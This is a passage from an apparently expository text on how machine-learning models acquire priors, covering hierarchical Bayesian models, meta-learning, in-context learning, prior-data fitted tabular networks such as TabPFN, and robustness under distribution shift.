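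Even a fully specified prior doesn't always let us predict what a learner will do where its examples run out. Izmailov's experiments used a simple bell curve as the prior for each weight, yet the collapse on corrupted images came as a surprise. A prior on weights is hard to translate into predictions, whereas a prior on slopes or curves describes the predictions directly. Few-shot learners that acquired their priors from data don't even have parameters like m, t or ℓ to look up.

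## How a prior is learned from many small tasks

A learner that acquires its prior from data uses whole tasks much as an ordinary learner uses single examples. It needs several tasks to learn what they have in common, and it may go wrong on a task unlike any it has trained on. An observer can read the learned prior off a few parameters in the simplest models, but in neural networks the prior lies in thousands of initial weights, and researchers disagree about what those weights contain.

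### A prior learned from eight objects

Suppose you empty several bags of marbles and find that some hold only black marbles and others only white. You then draw one black marble from a new bag. You would probably guess that the rest of that bag is black too, because you have learned from the earlier bags that each bag holds a single colour. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, built a model that makes this inference.

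In the model, each bag has its own share of black marbles, and these shares come from a distribution with two parameters. One, β, is the average share of black across all bags. The other, α, describes how mixed a typical bag is, and a small α means that most bags are nearly uniform. After one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next is black is

(αβ + 1) / (α + 1)

With β = 0.5, this comes to 0.95 if α is 0.1 and 0.55 if α is 10. So α and β are the prior for a new bag, and α determines how much a single marble counts as evidence. The model is hierarchical because it also learns α and β, starting from a weak assumption about their values.

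Kemp and colleagues showed the model ten bags of black marbles and ten bags of white marbles. After one black marble was drawn from a new bag, the model predicted that 99% of that bag's marbles were black. A version with α and β fixed at their starting averages predicted 75%, and would have done so whatever the earlier bags contained. When the earlier bags were mixed, with 10% to 40% black marbles, the full model learned that one marble is weak evidence about the rest of its bag, and after drawing a black marble it still predicted more white than black in the new bag.

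The same model can learn from very little data in total. In an experiment by other researchers, 17-month-old children spent eight weeks playing with two objects from each of four invented categories. Objects in a category shared a shape but differed in size, colour and texture. The children then saw an object from a new category and had to choose which of three others belonged with it. Children that age don't normally favour shape, but these children picked the object with the same shape 70% of the time, and 65% in a repeat of the experiment. Given the same eight objects, Kemp and colleagues' model also preferred the shape match.

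The model could learn this strong prior from few examples because its designers had specified beforehand that objects have a shape, a colour, a texture and a size, and that unseen values of each could turn up later. Children who had the same training without hearing the category names did not extend the preference to new categories. The model does not explain this finding, since it predicts that they should have extended the preference if they understood which objects belonged together.

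A prior learned from few tasks is itself uncertain, even if each task comes with plenty of examples. With β fixed at 0.5, how strongly 64 marbles can favour α = 0.1 over α = 1 depends on how they are divided among bags. Two marbles from the same bag match with probability 0.95 if α = 0.1 and 0.75 if α = 1, so each matching pair favours α = 0.1 by a factor of 1.27. Matching pairs from 32 different bags together give odds of about 2,200 to 1. If the 64 marbles come from only two bags, 32 from each, and match within each bag, the odds are only about 17 to 1. If each marble comes from a different bag, the marbles provide no evidence about α.

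Simulations by Kemp and colleagues, in which β was also unknown, gave the same ranking. With two bags, the model's uncertainty was low for those bags but high for bags in general. For a fixed number of examples, providing two from each of as many bags as possible taught the prior best.

A learner also has to identify where its prior applies. Shape is a good guide to the category of a solid object but a poor one for a substance such as sand. An extended version of the model could sort categories into kinds and learn a separate α and β for each kind. Given two examples from each of four categories, it learned to match solid things by shape and non-solid things by material.

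### Learning where to start

Neural networks usually have no parameter like α to adjust. Meta-learning can put the prior into the network's starting weights instead. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-SGD*, described a method that also learns how far, and in which direction, each weight should move in response to the first examples. Let θ be the starting weights and η a list of step sizes, one for each weight. Each round of training goes as follows:

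1. Draw a few tasks, each with a support set and a query set.
2. For each task, measure the loss (the average error) of the starting weights on the support set, and work out its gradient, which gives the change in loss for a small change in each weight.
3. Take one step to get weights adapted to that task: θ′ = θ − η ∘ ∇L_support(θ), where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry.
4. Measure the loss of the adapted weights θ′ on the query set.
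5. Adjust θ and η slightly to reduce the total query loss across the tasks, then throw the adapted weights away.

The whole procedure searches for the θ and η that minimise

E[ L_query( θ − η ∘ ∇L_support(θ) ) ]

where E is the average over tasks. The starting weights don't have to be good at any task. They have to be good after one step.

A problem with a single weight shows why this amounts to learning a prior. Each task is to estimate an unknown number c from one noisy example x, and the learner's only weight, w, is its estimate. If the loss is half the squared error, the adapted estimate is

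w′ = w − η(w − x) = (1 − η)w + ηx

Suppose that c has mean μ and variance τ² across the practice tasks, and that the noise has variance σ². The average squared error of w′ is then smallest when

w = μ and η = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Bayes' rule gives the same estimate for a normal prior with the mean and variance of the practice numbers. The starting weight is the centre of the prior, and a small step size means a strong prior. If the practice numbers average 10 with a variance of 4, and the noise has a variance of 1, the step size is 0.8. An example of 15 then gives an estimate of 14. If the practice numbers have a variance of only 0.25, the step size is 0.2 and the same example gives 11. For a number far outside the practice range, such as 100, the two learners' estimates average 82 and 28. Both are badly wrong, but anyone who knew the starting weight and step size could have calculated the errors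 beforehand. No such simple formula exists for a network with thousands of interacting weights.

An earlier method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), learns only the starting weights and leaves the step size to the researcher. Li and colleagues compared MAML with Meta-SGD on sine curves, which a small network had to reconstruct from 5, 10 or 20 points after a single step. Meta-SGD had the lower error in every case, and MAML's error rose further when they increased its step size from 0.01 to 0.1. Before the networks could learn a new curve from as few as five points, both methods required training, which here used 240,000 curves in 60,000 batches of four.

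### Near and distant tasks

How such a network behaves on a new task depends heavily on how far that task is from the practice tasks. Bencomo and colleagues used Meta-SGD to train 430 networks on three kinds of task, whose inputs were small images or strings of bits. They compared four architectures: the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a stack of fully connected layers; the convolutional network; the LSTM, which reads its input in sequence and keeps a memory; and the transformer. The meta-trained networks always took one adaptation step. The study compared them with networks of the same design that started from random weights and took up to 200 ordinary training steps.

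In the easiest test, the networks learned concepts such as "red and striped" from labelled examples drawn from only 16 possible objects. The test concepts came from the same source as the practice concepts. With five examples, the meta-trained networks scored between 82.3% and 85.8%, whatever their architecture or input, while networks that started from random weights scored between 63.5% and 73.4% after 200 steps. With 15 examples, the meta-trained networks scored between 95.5% and 96.5%, and the others between 85.9% and 90.8%. A shared learned prior therefore made very different networks perform almost equally well on familiar kinds of task.

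The second test was the remainder problem described earlier. In an easier version, the networks were trained on odd divisors up to 40 and tested on even ones, so most new divisors lay between two familiar ones. With 20 examples, the mean squared error of an LSTM reading bit strings rose fifteenfold, from 0.066 on the training divisors to 0.997 on the new ones. The prior was less reliable on the new divisors but still much better than none, since a randomly initialised LSTM had an error of 5.252 on them even after ten steps.

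In the harder version, where networks practiced on divisors from 1 to 20 and were tested on 21 to 40, the prior made performance worse. With 20 examples, the meta-trained LSTM's error rose from 0.027 to 99.4, while the randomly initialized LSTM had an error of 45.8 after ten steps. The size of the difference depended on the architecture. An MLP reading images had an error of 62.3 with meta-training and 60.1 without it. With 20 examples, every meta-trained network did worse than its randomly initialized counterpart after ten steps, although two meta-trained MLPs did slightly better when the comparison allowed only one step.

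With 100 examples instead of 20, the LSTM's error rose to the 113 mentioned earlier, while the randomly started network's error after ten steps fell from 45.8 to 21.8. But Bencomo and colleagues gave the meta-trained networks only one step, so the results don't show how quickly further training would have overcome the prior.

The third test used Omniglot, the collection of handwritten characters. The networks were given five examples of each of 20 characters from unfamiliar alphabets. A transformer scored 89.6% after training on all 30 alphabets in the training set, but 55.4% after training only on ancient alphabets. A convolutional network's score fell much less, from 94.9% to 89.8%. It is built to treat a shape the same way wherever it appears in the picture, so it relies less on training for this.

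The number of alphabets does not explain the losses. Practice on the five European alphabets barely lowered scores, while practice on the twelve ancient ones lowered them more. The transformer's score after European practice matched its score after practice on all 30 alphabets to three decimal places, which is odd and worth checking.

The table shows separately how much performance drops on unfamiliar tasks and whether the prior helped at all. The last column gives the results of randomly initialized networks on the new tasks, after ten steps for arithmetic and 200 for Omniglot.

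| Test | Practice resembled the test | Practice differed from the test | No practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd to even divisors, LSTM on bits (error) | 0.066 | 0.997 | 5.252 |
| Divisors 1–20 to 21–40, LSTM on bits (error) | 0.027 | 99.4 | 45.8 |
| Divisors 1–20 to 21–40, MLP on images (error) | 0.224 | 62.3 | 60.1 |
| Ancient to other alphabets, transformer (accuracy) | 89.6% | 55.4% | 11.9% |
| Ancient to other alphabets, convolutional network (accuracy) | 94.9% | 89.8% | 73.6% |

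No one could have predicted the scores in the second numerical column from those in the first. The LSTM on bit strings had the lowest error of any network on divisors from 1 to 20 and the highest on divisors from 21 to 40.

### How many tasks are enough

The marble example suggests that a learner needs many tasks before it can form a reliable view of tasks in general. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured how many tasks this takes for a small transformer that learns in context. Each task was a linear rule with eight coefficients. The transformer read up to 16 noisy examples of a rule and predicted the next output. The researchers drew a fixed pool of rules from a normal distribution, trained the transformer on examples from that pool, and tested it on new rules from the same distribution.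 They varied the size of the pool but kept total training at 128 million sequences.

The advantage of such a simple task is that one can calculate what an ideal Bayesian would predict under different priors. A "memoriser" believes that only the rules in the pool exist. It estimates the coefficients as a weighted average of those rules, where the weight of each rule is proportional to

exp(−S / 2σ²)

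Here S is the rule's total squared error on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Given a rule it has never met, the memoriser tends to settle on whichever pool rules fit best. A "generaliser" believes that any rule from the normal distribution is possible, and estimates the coefficients by ridge regression:

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X holds the example inputs, y the outputs, and I is the identity matrix.

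With up to about 64 rules in the pool, the transformer behaved like the memoriser and did badly on new rules. With more rules, its predictions moved towards those of the generaliser. To find the threshold, Raventós and colleagues increased the amount of training for each pool size. Extra training made the transformer more like the memoriser when the pool was below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, and more like the generaliser when it was above. Above the threshold, the transformer therefore learned a broader prior than its training data strictly supported, since the memoriser's predictions would have scored better on the training objective.

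The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from about 16,000 rules at 8 coefficients to about 65,000 at 32. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, presumably because it had less capacity to memorise. A stronger penalty on large weights also lowered the threshold, but somewhat reduced accuracy.

Anyone who knows which side of the threshold a model is on can predict its answers with one of the two formulas. Near the threshold, the transformer matched neither formula closely, and its behaviour also depended on how long it had trained. In small transformers below the threshold, predictions first moved towards the generaliser and later back towards the memoriser. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) derives a similar pattern mathematically and confirms it in simulations. Test loss rises as training goes on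 when there are few tasks, even though training loss keeps falling, but both fall steadily when there are many.

Later studies support the shift from memorising to generalising, but they complicate the idea of a single threshold. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the shift in every setting it examined, including predicting draws from urns. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), the tasks were Markov chains, random sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. Above roughly 256 chains, the model could memorise only some of them, and the trend suggested it would memorise none above about 5,000. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) reports that more varied tasks narrowed the gap between familiar and new tasks for both types of learner it compared, but made one of them less accurate on its training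 tasks.

All the new rules in the 2023 experiment came from the same distribution as the pool. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) tested models on rules from outside the training distribution. Each rule was a point on a sphere. The training rules came only from a cap around one pole, and the test rules lay around the opposite pole. Models trained on a narrow cap failed on the test rules, but those trained on caps reaching at least about 120 degrees from the pole, which is three quarters of the surface on an ordinary globe, did well across the whole sphere. This angle was the same for every number of coefficients tested. The range of the practice tasks therefore matters as well as their number, as it did for divisors and alphabets.

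Any of these thresholds is hard to apply to a language model because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks, let alone count them.

### Copying a chosen prior into a network

If practice tasks determine the prior, a researcher could choose a prior first and then create tasks to match it. McCoy and Griffiths call this inductive bias distillation. Their experiment on formal languages, described earlier, used a hand-written prior over languages built from a few basic operations, such as repeating a unit any number of times. Simpler languages have a higher probability under this prior. They drew 25,000 languages from it and trained an LSTM on them with MAML.

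McCoy and Griffiths then trained the network on English, using up to 8.6 million words that parents spoke to their children. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. On the full dataset, the distilled prior barely mattered, and the best networks scored 19.66 with it and 19.75 without it. With half the data, networks of the same size scored 22.7 with the prior and 23.4 without it. The prior lowered perplexity most, from 57.4 to 51.2, in a much smaller network trained on one thirty-second of the data.

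However, large networks gained little when data were very scarce, so the benefit did not simply shrink as the data grew. McCoy and Griffiths suggest that a network needs a certain amount of English to adapt its prior, and that larger networks need more. The prior was built for formal languages with at most ten symbols, while the English vocabulary had about 17,000 words. A prior learned from very different data may therefore help least when data are scarcest, which is when it would be most useful.

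McCoy and Griffiths also checked whether the network had acquired the prior they intended. They repeated the distillation without the operation for repeating units, and then without "synchrony", an operation that makes separate parts of a string match. On formal languages, removing an operation made the networks worse at languages that needed it, as expected. The results on English matched expectations less well. Removing synchrony also hurt performance on repeated phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". They had expected synchrony to explain why distilled networks were better at predicting a sentence they had just seen, but networks without it showed the same effect. They conclude that distillation reliably transfers a prior within the range of the practice tasks, but has "less predictable" effects outside that range.

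*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) trains a network entirely on invented sequences that share some statistics with text but contain no language. The network therefore has to infer everything about a real language from the text in its input.

Well and colleagues (2026) doubt that distillation transfers a prior at all. Their *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* argues that MAML only gives the network a favourable starting point. A Bayesian learner keeps weighing its prior against the data as it learns, but the network's later training doesn't refer back to its starting point. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on small samples of each new language after 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues continued for about 55 passes, the network increasingly memorised its examples and became worse at predicting new strings.

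Stopping early arguably acts as a prior, because it keeps the network close to its starting point. In the one-number problem above, a single step of the right size gave exactly the Bayesian answer. But Well and colleagues argue that the proofs that early stopping matches the Bayesian answer cover only linear regression with a normal prior, and that nothing ensures a fixed number of passes strikes the right balance in a large network.

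They also tested how far the network's rules extend. The language AⁿBⁿ consists of strings of n A's followed by n B's. The Bayesian model learned the rule exactly, so it works for any n. After 1,000 training strings with n up to 16, the network scored perfectly on McCoy and Griffiths's measure, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings. But it predicted the end of a string correctly only up to n = 38, and beyond that it predicted the end too early, by a growing margin. Training on a hundred times more strings raised the limit only to 45. The test used one of the 40 networks that McCoy and Griffiths had published, though Well and colleagues expect the others to behave similarly. The failure is systematic enough to predict once someone has seen it, but the original score did not reveal it.

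Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, argue that the network learns mechanisms such as counting, not a prior. They meta-trained LSTMs on 5,000 formal languages, in some cases favouring simple languages and in others more complex ones. They found no clear difference in how well the networks generalised, although those trained on complex languages should have done worse if they had absorbed the preference. Meta-training on a single language, such as one with equal numbers of A's, B's and C's, helped as much as training on all 5,000, provided that the language required something like counting. Simpler languages that required no counting gave little benefit. GRUs, another type of network, cannot learn to count in this way and gained nothing from the same meta-training.

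Goodale and colleagues conclude that meta-training gives a network useful mechanisms, such as a counter, instead of a preference for simple rules. Their account also fits the finding that when an operation is removed from the practice languages, the network does worse on languages that need it, since training would no longer encourage the corresponding mechanism. They did not look for the counter inside the networks, and they tested only formal languages.

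If they are right, inspecting the practice tasks predicts behaviour less reliably than it seems to. An observer who saw that most of the practice languages were simple would expect the network to prefer simple rules, and might miss that its behaviour depended on a counter. The single-language result also limits what one can conclude from the regression experiments. A network may need thousands of varied tasks to learn how the tasks are distributed, but one may be enough when every task depends on the same mechanism.

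## Tabular models trained on invented datasets

Researchers have also copied hand-written priors into networks that make predictions from tables, where each row is a case, such as a patient, and each column is a measurement. These prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) are transformers trained on invented datasets until they predict roughly as a Bayesian with the chosen prior would. They are the closest thing to a large, practical model whose designers wrote down its prior. Knowing that prior helps surprisingly little in predicting what a PFN does when new rows come from a different source than its examples.

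### From invented tables to real ones

Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, describes the training procedure, which repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw a data-generating process from the prior.
2. Use the process to generate a table of labelled rows.
3. Keep the labels of some rows, the support set, and hide the labels of the others, the query rows.
4. Adjust the transformer's weights to raise the logarithm of the probability it gives to the hidden labels.

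After training, the network learns in context. It takes the labelled rows and the new rows of a real table as input and predicts the missing labels in a single pass, without changing its weights.

The network approximates what statisticians call the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

D is the set of labelled rows, x is a new row, y is its label and φ is a data-generating process. The integral averages the predictions of every process in the prior, weighting each by its probability given D.

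The bags of marbles show why predicting hidden labels leads to this formula. Suppose the invented datasets are the earlier bags with α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, where a second marble is black 95% of the time if the first one is. A network that is given one black marble and must predict a hidden one gets the best average score by predicting black with probability 0.95. This is also the Bayesian answer, and the network doesn't have to compute an integral to produce it.

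The best-known PFN is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs. Its prior consists mainly of structural causal models, in which each variable is calculated from its causes plus some noise. *TabClustPFN* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that TabPFN is trained on about 130 million invented datasets, with nonlinear interactions, uneven noise, and both numerical and categorical columns. The prior is in effect a program for inventing tables. Someone with access to it can inspect the tables it produces but can't work out a prediction for a real table by hand, which is possible with a simple Gaussian process.

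The first TabPFN was meant for tables of up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes the current version, which came out in September 2026 and supports up to 1 million rows and 6,000 columns. By default it combines eight passes over rearranged copies of the table. The weights are free for research and evaluation, but commercial use requires a paid licence.

Learning from a million rows is no longer few-shot learning, but the same weights also work on small tables. *Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?* (Li, Hsieh and Cheng, 2026) used TabPFN-3.5 to predict measurements such as etch depth from sensor readings in chip factories. Each of the six production conditions had between 241 and 1,226 measured wafers. TabPFN-3.5 had the smallest average error of nine models in all six conditions, at 35% to 69% of the standard deviation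 of the measurements.

Their tests kept wafers from the same production lot together but mixed early and late lots, so they do not show what happens when a process drifts. The researchers describe an etching line where an earlier model's average error rose from 10.03 to 44.34 with a new product. Processing time had been only weakly related to etch depth, but the relation became strong with the new product.

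### What the written prior leaves open

In training, the support and query rows are drawn independently from the same process. A PFN therefore predicts as if new rows resemble the labelled ones, as Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN*. If the rule linking inputs to labels changes, as it did on the etching line, even the exact Bayesian formula gives a wrong answer, and its uncertainty estimate does not account for the change.

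If only the inputs change, the exact formula can still give a reasonable prediction for a distant row, with suitable uncertainty, provided the prior covers the true rule. But the network only approximates the formula, and rows far from the support set are rare in training, so large errors on them add little to the training loss. Nagler notes that a fixed transformer will not normally match the formula exactly, and that it is not guaranteed to behave in a Bayesian way on tables larger than those it trained on.

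The design of the network also affects its predictions. In *State-Space Models for Tabular Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Koch, Wever and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of network on the same prior. The order of the rows should make no difference to a Bayesian, and a standard transformer ignores it. The other two networks read the rows in sequence, and their predictions changed when the researchers shuffled the table. Nobody could have foreseen this dependence from the prior alone. Averaging over several shuffles reduced it.

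Pickens, Gohel and Satya (2026) used TabPFN's internal features, together with a second network, to infer the parameters of scientific simulators, and compared the results with reference Bayesian answers (*Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation*). The features often preserved the plausible range of each parameter on its own, but on some tasks the method misrepresented how the parameters vary together. A classifier could tell the method's samples from the reference samples with a median accuracy of 64% on ten standard tasks and 87% on three time-series tasks, where 50% would mean a perfect match. Some of this error may come from the second network.

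### Errors that more rows do not remove

Nagler analysed how the bias of a PFN's predictions, and their variation between random draws of the labelled rows, change as the table grows. This variation measures one form of repeatability.

The scatter shrinks if no single row has much influence. If replacing one of n rows changes the prediction by at most a constant times n^(−a), the scatter is at most of the order n^(1/2 − a). A transformer combines rows through attention, which gives them weights that add up to one, so each row has little influence in a large table. For a one-layer transformer, Nagler proved that the scatter falls in proportion to 1/√n, and the variance in proportion to 1/n, whatever the network learned in training.

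Bias is harder to remove. To be unbiased across a wide range of possible rules, a predictor must eventually rely only on rows close to the new one, so that relabelling the distant rows almost arbitrarily would not change its prediction. Attention gives similar rows more weight but never gives the others zero weight, so relabelling distant rows does change the prediction, and some bias should remain.

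Nagler checked this with the first TabPFN, which had trained on tables of up to about 1,000 rows. He used 500 simulated datasets with five inputs, in which the probability of a positive label followed a sine wave. As the tables grew, the variance kept falling in proportion to 1/n, but the bias levelled off at about 1,000 rows. When Nagler based each prediction on only the nearest rows, 500 at most, the bias kept falling, though the variance was slightly higher.

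The exact Bayesian answer does not have this limit. Under mild conditions it converges to the closest rule the prior allows, so anyone reasoning from the prior alone would have expected the bias to keep shrinking. Beyond 1,000 rows, extra data mostly reduced the variance of this version of TabPFN's predictions rather than their small remaining bias. The test rows came from the same source as the labelled rows, so the experiment did not directly test distribution shift, and later versions have a different architecture.

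PFNs also avoid one cause of poor repeatability. The copies of BERT described earlier disagreed because each was fine-tuned separately. Users of a PFN do no training, so two people who give the same version the same table and settings should get essentially the same predictions, whether or not they are correct.

### Silent failure and an alarm for it

Nguyen and colleagues tested TabPFN-2.5 and a rival PFN, TabICLv2, on 14 datasets in which the new rows differed from the labelled ones. Seven were ordinary tables, and the other seven were images or text that other pretrained models had converted into columns of numbers. On seven of the 14 datasets, accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, their threshold for a harmful shift. The researchers describe such failures as silent because the PFN keeps returning predictions as usual.

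The changes ranged from a gain of 9.4 points on the Adult Income data to a loss of 83.5 points on Covertype, a dataset of forest types. Nguyen and colleagues build on Nagler's analysis to offer a partial explanation. In an idealised one-layer network, attention spreads evenly across the labelled rows as new rows become extremely unfamiliar, so all the new rows get the same prediction. This resembles the drift to a constant that Kang and colleagues found in other networks. In Adult Income, the new rows were women, fewer of whom had high incomes, so predicting "low income" for everyone was often right. In Covertype, the new rows came from elevations with different tree species, and the constant prediction was mostly wrong. Nguyen and colleagues regard the single constant as the limit of a trend and do not claim that real models reach it.

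They also built an alarm called CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement), which needs no labels for the new rows. It works on a batch of 128 rows at a time:

1. Set aside some labelled rows from the familiar source, called the anchor.
2. Record the PFN's predictions for the new batch.
3. Fine-tune the last part of the network, the decoder, for 50 steps with two aims: to predict the anchor labels correctly, and to move away from the recorded predictions on the batch.
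4. Measure the loss on the anchor, then restore the original weights.
5. Compare this loss with the losses from 50 earlier runs on batches known to be familiar. If it falls in the lowest 5%, raise the alarm.

A low anchor loss is a warning sign that the batch is unfamiliar. The network uses much the same internal features for a familiar batch as for the anchor rows, so forcing it to change its predictions on the batch also damages its predictions on the anchor. When the batch is unfamiliar, changing those predictions interferes less with keeping the anchor predictions accurate, and the anchor loss can fall further.

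The table shows how often the alarm sounded. Ideally, the rate would be 0% for the first seven datasets and 100% for the last seven.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy (points) | Alarms with TabPFN | Alarms with TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes Readmission | +2.3 | 92% | 100% |
| Amazon Reviews | −1.5 | 8% | 13% |
| Credit Default | −2.8 | 100% | 24% |
| Folktables Income | −3.1 | 2% | 58% |
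| Bank Marketing | −4.4 | 98% | 100% |
| CelebA (faces) | −4.5 | 73% | 3% |
| CivilComments | −7.4 | 100% | 99% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | −8.9 | 19% | 100% |
| Waterbirds | −11.6 | 46% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | −12.4 | 100% | 99% |
| Heart Disease | −15.6 | 71% | 71% |
| PACS (drawings and photos) | −27.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Covertype | −83.5 | 100% | 100% |

Averaged over datasets, CALD detected 77% of harmful shifts with TabPFN and 95% with TabICL, but it also raised an alarm for 53% and 43% of the harmless ones, respectively. Nguyen and colleagues emphasise the better of the two models' results for each dataset, which is a detection rate of at least 99% on six of the seven harmful shifts. Someone who uses only TabPFN would miss most of the harmful batches from Camelyon17 and Waterbirds. The researchers suspect that TabPFN's smaller decoder weakens the signal.

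They conclude that none of the 15 existing methods they tried offers as good a balance between detection and false alarms. The advantage looks smaller in the averages. An alarm based on the model's confidence in its top answer detected 95% of harmful shifts, with false alarms on 55% of harmless ones. Another existing method, GradOrth, detected 76%, with false alarms on 36%. The failures were therefore not entirely silent, but it was harder to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones.

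Nguyen and colleagues show why any alarm of this type will struggle to do that. Accuracy falls only if the shift moves rows into regions where the model makes mistakes, but the alarm responds to movement anywhere. It also doesn't detect changes in the rule itself, like the one on the etching line.

CALD comes with two mathematical guarantees, both limited. If nothing has shifted, the chance of a false alarm is at most

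0.05 + 1/(50 + 1) ≈ 7%

This holds only if the settings are fixed beforehand. For the results in the table, the researchers used known shifted data to help choose the learning rate for each dataset. A fixed learning rate gave similar detection on average, and false alarms stayed close to the limit.

The other guarantee is that the expected anchor loss is lower for shifted batches than for familiar ones, but it holds only if the shift is severe enough. The researchers checked this condition on ten benchmarks, and none met it. They then measured the interference between the two aims directly, and on nine of the ten it was stronger for familiar batches, as the theory predicts. For moderate shifts, CALD therefore has only experimental support.

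### Writing shift into the prior

If a PFN fails because its invented datasets never shift, one remedy is to train it on datasets that do. Drift-Resilient TabPFN, from 2024, trains on causal models that change over time. When Nguyen and colleagues tried it on their 14 datasets, accuracy on the shifted rows fell by 1.4 percentage points on average, and by 2.2 points on the harmful shifts. It did measurably worse on PACS, CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds, and every harmful shift remained harmful. Those three datasets involve changes of image style, source or background, whereas the model's prior covers gradual change over time. The result therefore shows that a prior built for one kind of shift may not help with another, but not that the method fails on the drift it was designed for.

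How pretrained tabular models compare with other methods also depends on the kind of shift. Boosted trees have long been the usual choice for tables. They add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) compared three pretrained tabular models, including TabPFN-2.6, with boosted trees and other neural networks on 142 datasets. Some test sets were random samples of the same data, some came from a later period, and some came from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or country. The researchers tuned the traditional methods for each dataset but used the pretrained models without tuning.

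At least one pretrained model matched or beat every traditional method on about 70% of the datasets. The pretrained models did best on small tables with random test sets, and fell behind on new groups and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. They also seemed weak on later periods, but 57% of the datasets that tested this had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the rest. After the researchers accounted for size, the effect of new groups remained significant but the effect of time did not. Several of the researchers work at Prior Labs, so the result on new groups runs against their commercial interest. The rankings compare accuracy on the new data, and don't show how far each model's accuracy fell or whether the drop was predictable.

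The pretrained models' weakness on new groups may be partly due to the benchmark removing the column that identifies the group from many datasets. Traditional methods could still benefit from the grouping because the researchers tuned them on held-out groups, but the pretrained models had no access to the grouping. TabPFN-2.6 improved substantially when the researchers left the tables unchanged.

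Prior Labs has since expanded TabPFN-3.5's prior to include invented datasets whose query rows come from a different group than the support rows. On real tables with new groups and up to 100,000 rows, the model ranked sixth without the group column and first with it. When larger tables were included, it ranked ninth without the column and fourth with it, and tuned neural networks remained ahead. Prior Labs ran these tests itself. It also changed the architecture at the same time as the prior, so the improvement over earlier versions can't be credited to the new datasets alone.

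## Whether models that need fewer examples hold up better on shifted data

A model may rank first on data from a new hospital or country because it is better at the task everywhere, or because its accuracy drops less on the new data. Only the second would show that a strong prior helps with unfamiliar data in particular. To separate the two, researchers predict a model's accuracy on the shifted data from its accuracy on ordinary test data. The amount by which the model beats this prediction is its effective robustness.

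Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, get the estimate by fitting a curve to a set of standard models:

logit(expected shifted accuracy) = w × logit(ordinary accuracy) + b

Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and the fit determines w and b. If w = 1 and b = −0.8, the curve predicts 64% accuracy on the shifted data for a model with 80% ordinary accuracy. Suppose models A and B both have 80% ordinary accuracy. If A scores 64% on sketches and B scores 70%, A's effective robustness is zero and B's is about 6 percentage points. Model C, with 90% ordinary accuracy and 80% on sketches, is the best of the three at classifying sketches, but its effective robustness is also zero because the curve predicts 80% for it.

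A modification that ruins a model's ordinary accuracy can have high effective robustness and still be useless, so Singh and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the modification causes.

### A line that makes accuracy forecastable

The estimate is reliable only if the curve fits well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's ordinary accuracy against its shifted accuracy on a similarly stretched scale. For many pairs of datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a later reproduction of it, and 98.4% among 162 models that classified satellite images from later years.

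The models lost accuracy on the shifted data, but the size of the loss was predictable from the line. Someone who has tested a few models on the shifted data can therefore predict another model's accuracy on it from that model's ordinary accuracy alone. The prediction is for average accuracy and doesn't identify which inputs the model will get wrong.

Miller and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the training set. The models trained on fewer examples were less accurate on both tests but stayed on the same line. So for models trained from scratch, using fewer examples did not in itself change effective robustness, and any advantage few-shot learners may have must come from their prior.

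Pretraining moved models off the line only in some cases. Models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images became more accurate on both tests and stayed on the line. On wildlife camera photographs, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with cameras in new places but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

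A simplified model shows how such a line can arise and how a prior can move a learner off it. Suppose that the inputs form two round clouds in d dimensions, one for each class, centred on μ and −μ and with spread σ. A linear classifier multiplies the input's features by weights θ and goes by the sign of the total. The shift multiplies μ by α, adds a step of length β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, as before,

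Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ|θ|)

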